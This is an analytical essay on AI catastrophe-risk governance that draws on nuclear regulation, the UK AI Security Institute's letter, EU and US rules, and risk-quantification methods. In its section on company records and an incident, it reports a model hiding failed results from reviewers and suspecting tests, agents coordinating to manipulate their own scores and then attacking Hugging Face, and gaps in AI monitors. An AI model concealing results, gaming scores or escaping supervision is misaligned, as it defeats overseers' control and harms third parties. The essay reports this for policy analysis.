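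Part 53 also shifts the job of proposing risk measures and targets to applicants, subject to the NRC's approval. This makes technical sense because some new designs use molten fuel, for which "core damage" has no obvious meaning. But the applicant then both proposes the limit and calculates the risk, so the NRC must review targets rigorously enough to reject convenient ones. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that, besides meeting risk targets, applicants must show defence in depth and meet a fixed radiation dose limit for certain accidents. The NRC changed its proposal on health objectives after public comment, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*.

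In June 2026, the NRC accepted an industry method that owners of existing plants can use to decide whether a change needs the agency's approval. PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* describes the method as a risk-informed alternative to the older criteria. Owners who use it will rely more on risk estimates in decisions that the NRC may not review beforehand.

The Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement* reported that in July the NRC moved to drop its requirement to keep radiation "as low as is reasonably achievable". Under that principle, an operator who has met a limit must still make any further reductions that are reasonable, so the limit matters more without it. That month the NRC also proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, which *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes as possibly its most consequential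 in a generation.

The agency is also narrowing the work of the advisory committee that drafted the first safety goals. Under a rule announced on November 12, the committee will concentrate on significant safety issues and "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said this would focus the committee's expertise where it matters most. The change may save time on familiar designs, but those designs will probably get less outside review just as risk estimates gain influence over licensing.

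## What governments now say and require about AI catastrophe risk

The UK has no AI equivalent of the NRC's safety goals, but the government's own testers have given the Prime Minister a qualitative warning. On November 29, 2026, the directors of the AI Security Institute sent Andy Burnham a four-page letter, and he had them publish it the next day. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) expressed concern about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems without human involvement. They wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

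The directors argued that AI systems are taking over more of the work of developing AI, which speeds it up, and that people are finding those systems harder to monitor. They knew of no method for ensuring that a model always acts as its developers intend. They said they "believe, though remain highly uncertain," that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They described the possible harm only as "potentially significant".

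### A warning without a probability

That conclusion contains no probability. The Straits Times reports none from the rest of the letter, and neither do two longer accounts, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) and the German blog post *#waskannschonpassieren* (ai-monitor, 2026).

The directors' conclusion leaves much of Kaplan and Garrick's three questions unanswered. The directors described what could go wrong in general terms, said only that it "could" happen, and called the consequences "potentially significant". They also gave no date. Their conclusion could mean a 5% chance over twenty years or a 60% chance by 2028.

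"Highly uncertain" is also ambiguous. One person can be quite sure that a risk is one in ten, as with drawing a particular ball from a bag of ten. Another may think 1% and 50% equally likely, which averages to about 25%, but better evidence could move that estimate a long way in either direction. A minister would want to know which kind of uncertainty the directors had, because only the second kind makes further research so valuable.

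The directors had good reasons to avoid a number. The NRC's experience with the one-in-5-billion figure suggests that newspapers would have printed the number without its error band. But if the directors use the same sentence next year, nobody will be able to tell whether they think the danger has grown. A dated range, even a very wide one, would have helped.

### Company records, tests and an incident

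Much of the evidence for the first trend came from the companies. OpenAI reported that for each day its average researcher works, AI agents directed by that researcher now do nearly six eight-hour days of work, up from half a day at the start of the year. It also valued its use of research agents in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding pay in shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

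These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster the models improve. An agent might do six days of work on experiments that a researcher would not have bothered to run. The letter's discussion of the speed of progress drew on an outside assessment by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

The evidence on oversight included company data and the institute's own tests. According to ai-monitor, about 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flagged some 100,000 records of their work, and people looked at about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. If 20 of the flagged records showed something dangerous, reviewers who picked 50 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 20. Reviewers presumably start with the records that look worst, which improves the odds, but then they depend on an automated system to rank the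 records correctly.

The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as such a monitor. It missed 19% of the known safety violations when it reviewed records of another model's work, and 51% when it could also see that model's written reasoning. Two monitors that each miss 19% would together miss 3.6% if their errors were independent (0.19 × 0.19). But two copies of the same model will probably miss many of the same violations, so a second copy may add little, like a second pump when the same crew has maintained both incorrectly.

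Faisal also reports that the model hid failed results from reviewers and suspected in 85% of test runs that someone was examining it. In ai-monitor's account, the model "recognised" this, which is a stronger claim. A model that always suspected a test would score 100% even if it could not tell tests from real use, so interpreting the 85% requires knowing how often the model has the same suspicion during ordinary work. Whether or not the model can tell the difference, the result makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

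The letter also cited as evidence a July incident in which some 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other coordinated for five days to manipulate their own scores. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI learned of the attack when Hugging Face reported the break-in. The incident shows that agents can escape their developer's supervision on a large scale. It is much weaker evidence about whether people could regain control of a more capable system, because people did regain control of these agents.

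Two days after the letter, the institute published a technical report on the same subject, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026). It found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

### From the letter to the headlines

On November 30 Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the House of Commons' committees. He read the directors' conclusion aloud, including the words "highly uncertain". He added that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, but said that it was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist.

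*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) quotes Burnham on the tipping point and describes AI as advancing "much faster than anyone expected". It keeps some hedges, such as "could", but omits the directors' main qualification, "highly uncertain".

The press release also shifted the subject slightly. The directors had compared how fast AI capabilities were advancing with how fast people's ability to control them was advancing, while the press release put more weight on systems that "could build themselves without human control". These are different claims, because a company might automate nearly all its research and still be able to stop it, or might lose control of a system that had played no part in its own design.

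Journalists shortened the warning further. Woollacott (2026) added "soon" in the headline *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. In Denmark, Fischer-Nielsen (2026) called the letter ominous in *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden*, under a subheading about a new breakthrough whose makers risk losing control.

| Version | Main claim | Expression of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
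| Directors' letter, November 29 | AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them | "Highly uncertain" |
| Burnham to MPs, November 30 | The same, and the world is near a dangerous tipping point | "Highly uncertain" and not "all doom" |
| Press release, November 30 | AI could build itself, and the world is near a dangerous tipping point | "Could" |
| Woollacott's headline, December 1 | AI could soon operate without human control | "Could" |

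In 1975 the AEC's successor similarly left out the study's qualifications in its press release, although in that case the omission made the risk look smaller. Burnham handled the source better, because the government put the letter online about ten minutes after the press release and reporters could compare the two the same afternoon.

Burnham used the letter to support a partly diplomatic programme. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He proposed four guardrails: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and use of AI for public benefit. None includes a limit on risk. The institute may yet suggest one in the details of proposed international standards that it is due to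 publish before the G20 meets in Miami on December 14 and 15.

### The evidence Parliament could not see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard it is for outsiders to check the research behind such a warning. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and documents in return for the right to redact non-public information. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

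METR concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with substantial uncertainty. ai-monitor's summary of the letter reduces this to an estimate that models are improving about twice as fast because of AI, which omits the restriction to well-specified tasks and treats AI as the whole cause.

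The difference affects the size of the estimate. Suppose Anthropic's rate of progress rose from one unit a month to two. If AI accounts for between half and all of the extra unit, the company would have made between 1 and 1.5 units of progress a month without it, so AI multiplied its rate of progress by between 1.3 and 2. The top of that range is ai-monitor's version.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic on November 27 for METR's unredacted report on the company. Anthropic refused. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied on December 4 that the redacted material could help other developers move faster, and accepted that withholding it made METR's work harder to verify. Byrne (2026), in a letter of the same title, asked the same day for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that commercial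 sensitivity justified not publishing the material, but not withholding it from a committee that examines AI risks.

Anthropic's argument has some merit, because a leak that sped up its competitors could add to the risk that worries everyone involved. But the same argument would justify withholding any evidence of rapid progress, and the case for secrecy would grow stronger as the evidence became more alarming. Although the Reactor Safety Study was badly organised, the Lewis reviewers could use its own numbers to show that its claim about strontium in a river was wrong, whereas Byrne's committee cannot check METR's estimate in this way.

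### A testing body inside a ministry

The institute is part of a government department, so it lacks the NRC's formal independence. Ministers decide its budget, and the Prime Minister decided when to publish its warning. The warning was also convenient for him, because he had told the United Nations in September that the leading AI companies were a "multiplier of risk".

There is no sign that he influenced the letter's content. The directors' warning also went further than the government's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had gone two months earlier, which suggests that they were not simply repeating his views. Narayan took developers' fears seriously but said that one had to jump through quite severe "logical loops" to regard AI as an existential threat, according to Ahmed (2026), in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*.

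The letter also went beyond the institute's usual work. When the institute published its first report on AI trends, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stressed that the report was neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world risks. The letter contains both, although without numbers. Staff who are good at measuring what a model does in a test may not be able to forecast what will happen to a whole industry, and nobody outside the institute is known to have reviewed the forecast before it reached the Prime Minister.

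The institute also needs developers' cooperation. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. If companies can choose which models to share, the institute's results may not represent the models that matter most, and the institute has an incentive not to offend companies whose models it wants to test. This did not change with Burnham's announcement, in which he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

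Pressure for stronger measures has been growing. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the attack on Hugging Face. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), also objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, planned to keep chairing a public research funding agency while lobbying for Anthropic. The agency is separate from the institute, but the case suggests how small the pool of experts is. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026), a magazine article that asks whether the institute is still fit for purpose, describes it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow louder.

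The argument for giving the institute legal powers is that companies could no longer refuse its tests. But companies now show the institute unfinished models partly because it cannot punish them for what it finds, and they might share less with a regulator. A regulator would also have a reason to defend its past decisions, because evidence that a model it approved is dangerous also suggests that the approval was a mistake.

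Parliament could give the institute a right to test any advanced model and leave decisions about release to another body. The NRC does something similar when it commissions a study from Sandia and makes the regulatory decision itself. Companies would still have reason to fear a bad result, but the testers would have no earlier approval to defend.

### Washington and Brussels

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is also part of a larger department, the Department of Commerce, where it belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It has relied mainly on voluntary agreements with developers. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models in August but decided not to publish it. There may be security reasons for this, since a detailed list of dangerous capabilities could help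 an attacker, but outsiders cannot tell whether the framework's tests are strict. According to the Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026), advanced AI is exposing limits in both current testing and how the United States governs new risks.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and has much stronger legal backing. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act set August 2, 2026 as the date the Commission could start using these powers against developers of general-purpose models.

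| Body | Parent organisation | Access to models | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government department | Developers agree to it | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Standards agency in the Department of Commerce | Mainly by agreement | None |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | The Commission can require it | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

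Legal power alone is not enough to produce a good estimate of catastrophe risk. The EU office can order a company to hand over documents, but it still needs staff who can find the weak assumptions in them. The UK institute has a large technical staff but no legal power to compel companies to do anything.

### Numbers, thresholds and descriptions

European law comes closest to requiring a risk estimate. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold is based on size, like regulating reactors by their power output, and only determines which developers must assess their models.

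Developers can show they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to examine four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each, the developer has to write scenarios, model how the harm could occur, and estimate its probability and severity.

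The code lets the developer express the estimate in words, for example as a score such as "moderate" or as a grid that combines an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact. It also allows ranges of percentages and of damage in euros. The developer then compares the estimate with risk tiers it has defined itself. If the developer finds the risk unacceptable, it must act, for example by adding safeguards or holding the model back, and then repeat the assessment.

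California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California implements the act will affect AI policy well beyond the state.

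SB 53 sets a numerical threshold for the harm a catastrophe causes, but not for its probability. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The risk of such an incident only has to be "foreseeable and material". Developers must publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but they choose those thresholds themselves.

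Suppose a developer privately believes there is a one in 1,000 chance each year that its model will help someone kill 1,000 people. Under the European code it could report this as "unlikely" and "high". In California it could describe its tests and say whether the model had crossed the company's own threshold. A second developer whose estimate was one in 20 could report its risk in the same words, although the risk was fifty times greater. An NRC official would have both estimates as numbers and could compare them with a published limit.

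California's penalties follow from the same emphasis on disclosure. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own published framework. A developer that publishes a lax framework and follows it may therefore comply, though journalists and rivals can read and criticize it.

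The blogger at ai-monitor objects that regulation starts too late, because companies use their most capable models internally for months before release. This is largely true of the European rules, which depend on a company placing a model on the market. It is less true of California, where large developers must send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risk from internal use, although these summaries do not give the state a right to stop that use.

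The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The companies will choose their own auditors, who have some reason to be lenient if they want to keep a client.

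| Rule | Probability | Threshold | What leads to action |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Estimate required, but words are enough | Each developer defines its own risk tiers | The developer finds the risk unacceptable, or the Commission intervenes |
| SB 53 | None required | The law fixes the size of a catastrophe, and developers set capability thresholds | Missing or false disclosure, or a breach of the developer's own framework |
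| White House accord | None in the announced commitments | Minimum standards for controls due in January | No trigger in the announced commitments |

### When a government could block a model

American proposals differ most on what the government would have to prove. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress would require the government to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking a model. The bill would also override some state laws, and it would not require outside evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic promised to reword the provision on state laws.

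It is hard to show that a rare event is "imminent". If a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a million deaths, the average loss is 1,000 deaths a year, which most governments would consider intolerable. Yet a judge could reasonably decide that the danger was not imminent, because there is a 99.9% chance that nothing will happen this year. The UK directors' letter would not meet the test either, since the directors called themselves highly uncertain. Requiring proof of imminent danger protects companies from arbitrary decisions, but the public bears the risk when the evidence is poor. The NRC instead makes the applicant show that a reactor is safe enough.

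Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since suggested going further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. White's letter to Byrne mentions Amodei's five principles for legislation, which include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

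A compulsory wait has the advantage that nobody has to prove how likely a catastrophe is first. The arrival of a much stronger model triggers the wait, but somebody would have to define "much stronger", and the NRC once tried and failed to define a "large" release. The wait is also short for an outside review. The Lewis group needed a year to review the Reactor Safety Study, while the NRC staff who checked it in two weeks approved its method and missed its main faults.

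Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry standards organisation that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. An AI standards organisation could probably hire specialists faster than a ministry could. But the companies that pay for it would have an interest in lenient tests, so its value would depend on how closely the government supervised it.

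An international limit seems further off. According to Ahmed, Trump has called talk of AI risks a hoax, and the White House has reportedly urged G20 members to take a "hands off" approach to new global rules.

### Who builds the models and who checks them

The expert workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also considered who should build AI risk models, who should check them, how much of them to disclose and to whom, and whether the UN's climate panel offers a precedent for organising this work.

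Choosing who produces the risk estimate means trading off information against independence. Developers have the best data on their models but the most to lose from a high estimate. An AI safety institute has less to lose but sees only what developers share. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is a compromise in which an outside organisation does the analysis with the company's data. It gave METR much better evidence than it could have found in public, but let the company remove most of it from the published report.

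It is easier to decide who should check a risk estimate, because the checker should at least not be the company that built the system or someone that company picked. Reactor owners calculate their own plants' risks, but the NRC has its own risk model of every plant and can compare its results with theirs. No AI safety institute is known to have a similar risk model for each leading AI system. Without one, a reviewer can criticise a developer's assumptions but will find it hard to say how much changing them would change the risk estimate.

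Tiered disclosure means giving different readers different amounts of detail. The public might see the conclusions, error bands and main assumptions. A parliamentary committee might see the commercially sensitive data, and a few cleared specialists might see the steps of a possible biological attack. Byrne's request for a confidential copy amounts to asking for the second tier. This works only if someone other than the company can decide which tier evidence belongs in. Otherwise a company can move an embarrassing result out of the public tier by calling it sensitive. METR's practice of announcing its redactions is a useful minimum, since readers know that something is missing.

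The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published studies and does no research of its own. Outside experts and governments comment on its authors' drafts. Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors present to make sure it agrees with the full report. The panel also assigns probabilities to ordinary words, so that "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" means at least 90%. If the UK directors had used such a scale, readers would have known roughly what they believed, even without a precise figure.

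It would also help that the panel is international. A warning about American companies is harder to dismiss if both American and Chinese scientists have signed it than if it comes from one foreign government. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, already assesses published research for a group of governments.

AI differs from climate science in two ways that make the IPCC model harder to copy. Climate researchers publish most of their data, while companies hold much of the best evidence on AI and don't share it. A panel that assessed only public studies would have missed nearly all the evidence that METR found most informative. AI also changes faster. Full IPCC assessments come out six or seven years apart, while the share of Anthropic's research led by AI rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. An AI panel would therefore need short updates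 between its main reports, and reviewers ready to start before the drafts arrived.

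## Attempts to put numbers on AI catastrophe risk

The directors of the UK institute gave no probability, and the European and Californian rules let developers avoid giving one. Researchers have nevertheless started to estimate some. Some researchers build an estimate from the separate steps of an accident or attack, as reactor engineers do. Others ask specialists, or AI models, how likely a catastrophe is. A government could commission either kind of study, but the two differ greatly in cost and in the questions they answer.

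### Reactor methods adapted to AI

Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted PRA to AI. A reactor analyst can begin with the plant's drawings, but AI models have none, so the adapted method begins with a list of the system's features. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, the features fall into four groups: what the system can do, which subjects it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could affect. Assessors follow each feature forwards to the harms it could cause. They also work backwards from each harm to the features that would make it possible, as in a fault tree.

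Assessors then place each risk in a band, write down their evidence and assumptions, and collect the results in a report card. Wisakanto's group has published the method and a workbook for applying it, so the numbers depend on who fills in the workbook.

Probability bands suit poor evidence, but they are hard to add up. If 20 independent risks each have a yearly chance between one in 1,000 and one in 100, the chance that at least one occurs in a year could be anywhere from 2% to 18%. Bands also make progress hard to see. A safeguard that cuts a risk by more than three-quarters, from 0.9% a year to 0.2%, leaves it in the same band.

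### A ransomware attack in steps

Cyberattacks leave more records than other AI dangers, which makes them a natural place to start. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind they calculated

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

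Modest increases in several factors can multiply into a large increase in expected damage. Suppose 50 groups each make four attempts a year, one attempt in 20 succeeds, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises each factor by half, the damage rises about fivefold, to $101 million. Murray and colleagues found that all four factors contributed to the added risk and that none dominated across the nine models.

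The team estimated the damage without AI using figures from government agencies, police, security companies and past cases, mostly from before attackers used AI widely. A specialist checked each risk model. To estimate what AI adds, the team used two sets of test problems, with 40 hacking puzzles in Cybench and 40 real software flaws in BountyBench. Specialists estimated, for example, how many gangs would attack small companies with ransomware if an AI model could solve every problem up to a given difficulty.

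This was slow because the ransomware model had ten factors and the team asked about five levels of difficulty, so each specialist had to give 50 sets of estimates and then revise them after a group discussion. Each set contained a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the specialist's confidence that the true value lay between them. The team approached 43 specialists, nine agreed to take part, and they were asked about only one of the nine models.

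To produce estimates for all nine, the team told the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different specialists. A human specialist then looked for implausible answers. On the ransomware model, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Such gaps grow when the quantities are multiplied. If three are each 70% too low, their product is about 1/37 of the correct value. In some cases, the human specialists' estimate of the total added risk was more than ten times the AI's.

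Nobody knows which estimate was closer to the truth, but some answers were clearly inconsistent. The AI sometimes estimated that a model able to solve a harder problem would help attackers less, even though it had been told that the model could also solve all the easier ones. One human specialist gave a figure a third of the value without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

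Murray and colleagues also checked whether specialists gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, as people might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 and varied by specialist from 0.08 to 0.8. This tests consistency, not accuracy, because the whole group could be wrong.

In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available in October 2025 raised the expected damage. The team had chosen only attacks in which it expected AI to help attackers, which makes this result less informative. The team also advised against using its exact numbers to make decisions.

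### When capabilities rise together

Suppose an attack has five steps and an AI-assisted attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the attack is

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03

or about 3%. If the attacker always succeeds at all five or fails at all five, the chance is 50%, which is sixteen times higher. An evaluator who tested each step separately would see no difference between these two cases.

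AI capabilities tend to rise together. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. In the hypothetical case in the table below, attackers will have either a weak model or a strong one, and an analyst considers both equally likely. For a given model, the steps are independent.

| Chance at each step with the weak model | Chance at each step with the strong model | Average chance per step | Chance of completing all five steps |
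|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 30% | 70% | 50% | 9% |
| 10% | 90% | 50% | 30% |
| 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Analysts can allow for this by asking specialists how likely each step is if the earlier ones have succeeded. In the third row, a specialist should put the first step at 50% but the second at 82%, because success at the first suggests that the attackers have the strong model. The remaining steps should get 89%, 90% and 90%, and multiplying all five gives 30%.

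Murray and colleagues used a version of this approach, asking specialists to assume that the previous step had succeeded. This works if the specialists remember that all the earlier steps have succeeded too. If they consider only the step just before, they will answer 82% four times and arrive at 23%. Stating the AI model's test score in the question also helps, because it tells specialists roughly how strong the model is.

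Disagreement between specialists causes a similar problem. Suppose one specialist gives each of an attack's five steps a 90% chance of success and another gives each step 50%. Their estimates for the whole attack are 59% and 3%, which average 31%. If a simulation instead picked a specialist at random for each step, the chance of success would average 70% per step and only 17% for the whole attack. Murray and colleagues avoided this by taking all the values in each run from the same specialist.

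### Networks for setting thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to decide when an AI model's risk has become intolerable. A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, with a table giving the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes. When analysts enter new evidence, a computer recalculates the other probabilities. The proposed inputs include test scores, testers' attempts to misuse the model and evidence about how attackers behave.

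Their review of AI companies' own limits found that many relied on capability tests or narrow scenarios and had little empirical support. Microsoft's limit, for example, refers to "meaningful uplift" for attackers of low to medium skill. The AI company Magic has a more specific criterion, which is met if a model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find unknown software flaws or break critical infrastructure. Even this criterion measures the attacker's costs rather than the harm to victims.

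An invented case shows how a network could connect a test to a limit on harm. Analysts think there is a 20% chance that a new model makes phishing much more effective. If it does, they see a 30% chance that next year's losses will exceed a set amount, and otherwise a 2% chance. The overall chance is

0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.076

or about 8%. Testers then find that the model's messages fool volunteers. The analysts expect this result 80% of the time if the model is dangerous in this way and 10% of the time if it is not. The chance that it is dangerous therefore rises from 20% to

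(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.67

or 67%, and the chance of excessive losses rises to about 21%. If the government's limit were 10%, this one test would be enough to trigger an audit or a pause. A second positive test would raise the 67% to 94%, but only if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. Repeating the test on the same gullible volunteers would add much less.

Jackson and colleagues worked through the variables for phishing but did not propose a definitive threshold. In the workshop paper, they also describe two technical limits. Standard networks cannot contain loops, but attackers and defenders constantly respond to each other. The tables also grow quickly. An effect with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 rows and one with ten needs 1,024, and somebody has to supply a probability for each row.

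### Panels and automated forecasts

A forecasting panel can estimate the chance of a catastrophe without modelling the steps that lead to it. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on catastrophic risks in 2022. According to Hadshar, 89 experts took part, along with 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

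In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put it at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also gives the panel's separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. If AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050. If AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work, the figures are 1% and 5%. Some panellists doubted that a catastrophe would become so large, because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

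Panels can also estimate the value of safeguards. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports the views of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Over ten years, those yearly chances compound to 3% and 14%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* adds that the risk would fall back close to the baseline with two safeguards together, one of which is screening customers and orders for suspicious requests. A minister could use this comparison of the risk with and without safeguards even if both percentages were somewhat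 wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a public dashboard of forecasts by AI models, launched in September 2026. It uses the four models that score highest on an index of AI capabilities, with at most one per model family. Each model searches the web, reads sources, and submits probabilities with a short explanation, and the dashboard shows the median of the four. On September 10 the median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.01% within a year, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.

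The institute's main evidence that such forecasts deserve attention is that an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's own general forecasting test in July. Accuracy on ordinary questions is a good sign, but it cannot show whether a model is right about an event that has never happened. If no catastrophe occurs by 2030, that will favour a forecast of 0.47% over one of 5% by a factor of only 1.05 (0.9953 ÷ 0.95), so it would take many such periods to tell which forecaster is more accurate.

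### Comparing 0.3% with 25%

The institute contrasts the panel's 0.3% with a 25% estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Amodei's figure is more than 80 times higher, but the two figures cover different periods and different events.

| Who made the estimate | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity | By 2030 | 0.3% |
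| Expert panel, 2026 | The same | By 2050 | 2% |
| AIRO, September 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | By 2050 | 6% |
| Amodei, as the institute reports it | Human extinction | Next few decades | 25% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | By 2050 | 62% |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | Catastrophic outcomes, such as more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion of losses | 2025–2030 | More than 10% for each of 18 risks |

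Amodei's period is much closer to that of the panel's 2050 forecast, and using that forecast lowers the ratio to about 12. The difference in events could raise it again. Extinction is far worse than the death of 10% of humanity, so anyone who puts extinction at 25% should put the panel's event at 25% or more. The report the institute links to is about Amodei's "p(doom)", a loose term that some people use for extinction and others for any disastrous and permanent outcome. Without knowing which he meant, nobody can say exactly how far he and the panel disagree.

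The highest probability in the table, 62%, is for the least severe event, a serious disaster caused by AI by the middle of the century. The same experts think a global catastrophe is very unlikely, so readers could get opposite impressions of the panel depending on which figure a headline quotes.

The last row comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Westerman and colleagues, 2026), a survey covering 24 kinds of risk. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 85%. If they always happened together, it would be 10%. Calculating an overall probability from the survey therefore requires an estimate of how likely the risks are to occur together.

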